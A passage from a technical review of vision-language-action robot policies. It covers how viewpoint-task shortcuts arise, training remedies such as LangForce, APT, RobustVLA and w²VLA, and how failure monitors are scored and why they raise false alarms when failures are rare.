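$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

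If each laboratory has one camera position and one task, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, so the view reveals the task completely. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks in each laboratory, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The view still reveals which laboratory made the recording, but that only narrows the task to four possibilities. The laboratories have to share camera positions or tasks to remove the clue entirely.

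Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on one task filmed from one viewpoint and another task filmed from a second viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. The policy succeeded in only 20% of these trials and often did the task that belonged to the viewpoint. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75%, and the shortcut disappeared. The new demonstrations never showed the swapped combinations, so the policy did not simply memorise the right actions. Generating artificial images of each original task from the other viewpoint also raised success, to 55%.

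More varied training data can also make a policy perform worse. In a LIBERO experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, fell to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint. The effect of variety depends on whether the same view occurs with different tasks, which agrees with the bound on what language adds.

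The $\pi_{0.5}$ paper tested variety on a larger scale, training versions of the model on mobile-robot data from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did nearly as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Because a new home changes the objects, layout, lighting and background at once, the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety helped most.

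### LangForce: rewarding use of the instruction

Collecting new data is expensive, so other researchers have tried to get policies to make better use of the instructions in existing data. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) began by training a model without instructions. On 24 household tasks from the simulated benchmark RoboCasa, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. On LIBERO, a vision-only model scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, but 9.8% on Goal.

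These results avoid a problem with the earlier tests that removed the instruction from a trained policy, because an empty instruction can itself disrupt such a policy. They show that most of these tasks can be done without instructions, but not that a model trained with instructions ignores them. On SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, the vision-only model almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model succeeded 55.2% of the time, so the ordinary model must have been using the instructions there.

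LangForce aims to increase the ratio

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the demonstrated action $a$ given the images $v$ and the instruction $\ell$, and $p$ is its probability given the images alone. Take the kitchen in which 98% of demonstrations put the bowl on the stove and 2% put it on the plate. From the images alone, a movement to the plate has a probability of 2%. If the instruction raises this to 90%, the ratio is 45, or about 5.5 bits. A movement to the stove can gain almost nothing, because it was already likely. The objective therefore gives most weight to the few demonstrations in which the words matter.

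To estimate both probabilities, the model runs twice on each example. It has 64 extra tokens that collect information for the action head. In one run they come before the instruction and can take in only the images, and in the other they come after it and can take in both. The complete training loss is

$$\mathcal L=0.7\,\mathcal L_{\text{images and words}}+0.3\,\mathcal L_{\text{images only}}-0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{ratio}}$$

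The first two terms are ordinary flow-matching losses. When the robot is working, it uses only the run with both images and words, so the method doesn't slow it down.

In practice, Lian and colleagues replace the ratio with a measure of how well the model can predict the instruction from the images and the extra tokens. They take this measure from the run where the tokens have access only to the images. Strictly speaking, those tokens cannot contain information about the instruction that the images lack. The results are therefore better evidence that LangForce works than that the proposed explanation is correct.

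LangForce raised the average success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, while the extra tokens without the new objective raised it only to 57.5%. On RoboCasa, the average rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. When a real arm had to pick up one of four vegetables, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71. With a block of an unfamiliar colour, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary model in 2.

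Precise movement improved less. Success at stacking one block on another in SimplerEnv rose only from 29.2% to 33.3%. Lian and colleagues see their method as a way to use existing data better, and recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible. The ratio would have almost nothing to reward if every scene came with only one request.

### APT: pretraining the action head

Xu and colleagues blame a different part of training, the random values from which the action head starts. They argue that starting this way makes the head rely on images, and that its early errors also damage the vision-language model. If they are right, a head that has already learned to produce movements should make better use of language.

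APT first trains half of the action head's layers on images and movements, without instructions, and leaves the vision-language model unchanged. It then adds the other half of the layers and the instructions, and trains everything together. The first stage produces a policy that ignores instructions, but the idea is that once the head can predict movement from images, most of the remaining errors are ones that instructions can help correct.

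Xu and colleagues ran the clearest test, on a simulated pick-and-place benchmark with varied layouts. They trained versions of the same model with and without the pretrained head, and also tried protecting the vision-language model through knowledge insulation. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
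| Everything together | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Knowledge insulation | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Pretrained head, then everything together | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |
| Pretrained head, with knowledge insulation | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |

Pretraining the head helped far more with new objects than with familiar ones, as the explanation predicts. Protecting the vision-language model alone made little difference with new objects, so damage to that model can't be the whole problem.

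On a real arm, APT picked and placed familiar objects in 29 of 30 trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 27. With new objects, APT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 11. APT also performed well when one instruction contained two tasks in a row, whereas $\pi_{0.5}$ usually kept doing the first task and tried to put every object in the storage box.

#### New requests and moved objects

Xu and colleagues also ran two tests from LIBERO-PRO, one that moves the requested object and one that changes which object is requested in a familiar scene. The table shows success rates in percent for three of the suites. The APT results are for the version that also fine-tunes the vision-language model.

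| Model | Moved: Spatial | Moved: Object | Moved: Goal | New request: Spatial | New request: Object | New request: Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 20 | 17 | 38 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LangForce | 11 | 10 | 4 | 48 | 10 | 11 |
| APT | 62 | 24 | 10 | 62 | 17 | 20 |

LangForce does much better than $\pi_{0.5}$ on new requests but worse when objects move. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on the words that it neglects the images. The comparison can't establish this, because the two models also differ in their vision-language models and robot data. Testing the same model with and without LangForce's objective would show whether the objective causes the worse performance when objects move.

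APT improves on $\pi_{0.5}$ in every column except moved objects on the Goal suite. Xu and colleagues report that in most of these cases APT followed the instruction but could hit an obstacle, so better use of language doesn't remove invalid movements. Even in its best result, APT fails in more than a third of trials, so pretraining the head only partly solves the problem.

### RobustVLA: training against the worst disturbance

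The remedies so far mainly address policies that choose the wrong task. RobustVLA, by Guo and colleagues, instead targets disturbed images, instructions and commands. Its treatment of commands changes each demonstrated action $a$ by a small amount $\delta$, chosen to make the policy's error as large as possible:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{flow}}(a)+\max_{|\delta|\le 0.03}\mathcal L_{\text{flow}}(a+\delta)$$

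The first term preserves ordinary performance. The second trains the policy hardest on the actions that it predicts worst.

RobustVLA trains the policy to output the same movement when a disturbance to the images or instructions leaves the task unchanged. An algorithm chooses which disturbance to train on next, favouring those that currently increase the error most but sometimes selecting rarely used ones. The table compares RobustVLA with ordinary $\pi_0$ and with a version trained on randomly chosen disturbances. The figures are average success rates in percent, calculated from the individual results.

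| What Guo and colleagues disturbed | $\pi_0$ | Random disturbances | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 44.5 | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| Images | 62.6 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings | 74.8 | 67.2 | 76.9 |
| Instruction | 80.9 | 69.3 | 88.5 |
| All 17 disturbances | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

Success with dead pixels rose the most, from 20.8% to 93.8%. Results under different lighting and clutter hardly changed, since $\pi_0$ already handled both well. Success without disturbances stayed about the same, at 95.5%. Training with random disturbances helped with some kinds of image noise but lowered success with confusing instructions from 79.2% to 56.7%, so adding random noise to the training data is not a reliable remedy.

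Policies still struggled when their commands were disturbed. With an external force on the arm, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. Compounding errors are probably the reason. RobustVLA changes the action that the policy should predict, but the images still come from demonstrations in which the arm was on course, so the policy gets little practice at recovering from a disturbance. The noisy expert demonstrations that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proposed would provide that practice.

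On a real arm, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of disturbed trials after fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations of one task, while $\pi_0$ succeeded in 65% after fine-tuning on 100.

### w²VLA: separating objects from skills

A policy can find the right object and still do the wrong thing with it. Tsagkas and colleagues trained policies on pairs of tasks, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana backwards by 5 centimetres, with 16 demonstrations of each. They then swapped the actions, for example by asking the policies to rotate the banana. $\pi_{0.5}$ and OTTER, a smaller VLA, usually went to the banana but moved it backwards, as in training.

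Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this to action heads that process information about objects and skills together. Their model, w²VLA, receives the names of the object and the skill separately. It uses the object's name to map where that object is in the image, and the skill's name to determine what to do there. During training, the researchers hide the detailed image features half the time, so that the policy can't always infer the skill from the object's appearance.

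All three models scored between 93% and 96% on familiar combinations, on a scale that gives credit for the right object, the right skill and completing the task. On swapped combinations, w²VLA scored 91.7%, $\pi_{0.5}$ 38.2% and OTTER 30.6%. Tsagkas and colleagues also removed parts of the design in one of the four scenarios. When they stopped hiding the image features, the score on swapped combinations fell from 94.4% to 58.3%. When they gave the policy the skill before the object's location, it fell to 55.6%. These results support the explanation that the policies had tied each skill to an object's appearance, but they come from a small set of simple tasks.

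w²VLA still nearly always failed on LIBERO-Plus when the camera changed, because its map works only with the training camera. Its score fell by 29 points when starting poses changed and by 21 when layouts changed. Rewording the instructions had no effect, but only because a separate language model turned each new wording into the same pair of names before it reached the policy. w²VLA also coped with changed lighting, but this isn't a particular advantage of the design, since $\pi_{0.5}$ does too.

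### How well can a monitor predict failure?

If training can't remove a failure, a monitor may still be able to stop the robot or call for help. A monitor gives each trial a score, and a higher score means failure seems more likely. Researchers usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed trial scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

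Suppose two failed trials score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a failed trial with a successful one. The failed trial scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

#### Monitoring movements

The simplest monitors use only the robot's commands. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) compared several of these monitors in simulation on three small policies. VQ-BeT chooses movements from a set of discrete codes, Diffusion Policy generates them from noise, and ACT outputs them in chunks. None of the three is a large VLA such as OpenVLA or $\pi_0$.

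| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerkiness | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Breaking a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals suggest that the policy is going back and forth without making progress. Speed is a poor predictor of failure because a robot can fail with smooth, slow movements. For Diffusion Policy, trials that broke the speed limit more often were slightly more likely to succeed, and Gupta suggests that successful trials involve larger, more confident movements. A speed limit may still prevent damage.

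Another sign of trouble is a policy that repeatedly changes its planned actions. Successive action chunks overlap in time, so a monitor can compare the actions that the old and new chunks contain for the same moment. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a monitor that measures this disagreement relative to the arm's speed, because an error of a few millimetres matters more during a slow grasp than during a fast reach. The monitor also averages the disagreement over time, since a single change of plan can be a sensible correction.

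This approach can miss a robot that is stuck. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes failures in which successive chunks remain very similar while the robot makes no progress. The $\pi_0$-FAST robot that froze with its gripper on a drawer handle may be such a case. *FailureSpot* therefore combines consistency with the size of the movements. It also finds that different VLAs tend to fail in different ways, which agrees with Gupta's results. A monitor that works for one model therefore needs testing again on the next.

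#### Reading internal signals

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that uses signals from a VLA's final layer. The detector is a small network trained on successful and failed trials from several tasks. The better of the detector's two versions had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks left out of its training and 0.81 on familiar ones, across four simulated tests with OpenVLA, $\pi_0$-FAST and two versions of $\pi_0$.

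The VLA's confidence in its action tokens was much less useful, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62 on new tasks. This makes sense if a policy can be confident about a memorised movement to the wrong place. Simply measuring whether the internal signals were closer to those of past successes or past failures gave an AUROC of 0.74, so most of the useful information was available without the trained detector.

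SAFE's training data has only one label for each trial, success or failure. If a robot grasps a pot correctly and then drops it, every step counts as part of a failure, including the good grasp. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) shows that such labels mix many normal actions with the failed ones. Relabelling the steps before the failure as normal separated the internal signals of normal and failed steps more clearly.

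SAFE can detect that a trial resembles earlier failures, such as missed grasps, dropped objects and frozen arms. None of its tests pairs a familiar scene with an instruction for a different task, so they don't show whether SAFE would detect a policy that ignores the instruction and smoothly performs the task it learned in that scene.

#### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A robot that detects a situation its training hasn't prepared it for can also call for help before anything goes wrong. Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes a VLA, from Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig's team, that stops when it is unsure. A person then demonstrates what to do, and the robot stores the new skill in a small add-on network called an adapter, which keeps it from overwriting older skills. According to the university, choosing demonstrations this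 way reduces the training needed by up to 20%. The announcement gives no figures for how often the robot stops when it should or how often it stops unnecessarily.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Römer and colleagues that compares at least two separately trained flow-matching policies. If the policies generate different movements, the demonstrations probably didn't show clearly what to do. The method reportedly needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than other ways of choosing them. The drawback is having to train and run more than one policy.

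Keller and colleagues use only one policy and score how far its internal signals are from those recorded on its training demonstrations. The score is close to 0 when the signals are near those from any demonstration and close to 1 when they are far from all of them. It performed about as well as two-policy methods on LIBERO's Long suite and took as little as a fiftieth of the time to compute. Separate scores for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joints can also show which input is unfamiliar. A combined score can detect familiar inputs in an unfamiliar combination, as occurs with a counterfactual instruction.

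An unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure, though. Keller and colleagues found that the usual LIBERO test mainly tests whether a score can identify tasks with too few demonstrations. It is a much weaker test of whether the score can predict which trials within a task will fail.

### Comparing movements with written plans

A monitor that checks only movements can't detect when a smooth movement goes to the wrong object. Gupta points out that whether an action is right also depends on the images and the instruction. Some VLAs output a plan in text before acting, as $\pi_{0.5}$ does with its subtasks, so a monitor could compare the plan with what the robot does next.

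*Says Left, Reaches Right* describes a case where such a check would help. When researchers reversed the side named in the plan, the robot either used the arm the plan didn't name or stopped. A program could catch the first error by comparing the word "left" or "right" with the arm that moves, but it would also need to detect when the robot stops. The researchers caused these mismatches, so the trials don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

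Checking a plan such as "pick up the butter" is harder, because the monitor has to find the butter itself and can make the same mistake as the policy. The robot's movement can also match a plan that is wrong. If the user asks for butter but the robot plans to fetch soup and does so, only a comparison with the original request will reveal the error.

### False alarms when failures are rare

A failure detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. AUROC compares one failed trial with one successful trial, so it doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the proportion of alarms that are correct falls as failures become rarer.

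SAFE's average AUROC on new tasks was 0.78. If the scores of failed and successful trials follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC will catch about 42% of failures at a threshold that gives false alarms in 10% of successful trials. SAFE's real-robot data contained 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. With that mix, the monitor would raise about 13 correct alarms and 3 false ones per task, so roughly four out of five alarms would be correct.

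Now suppose a robot at work makes 1,000 attempts and fails 10 times. The same monitor catches about 4 of the failures and raises 99 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. A supervisor who has to check every alarm may soon start to ignore them. The monitor is more useful for a policy that fails half the time, or for a new task, than for a job the robot almost always does correctly.

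Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more failures. SAFE sets its threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful trials to limit the share of future successful trials that trigger an alarm. The guarantee holds only if the new trials are statistically similar to the old ones, and trials of an unfamiliar task may not be.

A robot that keeps learning has a similar problem, because learning changes its scores. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a system that acts alone when its predicted uncertainty is low and otherwise asks an expert. As the robot's memory grows, the system's limit on the risk of failure remains valid only if developers reset the uncertainty threshold with fresh trials after every update.
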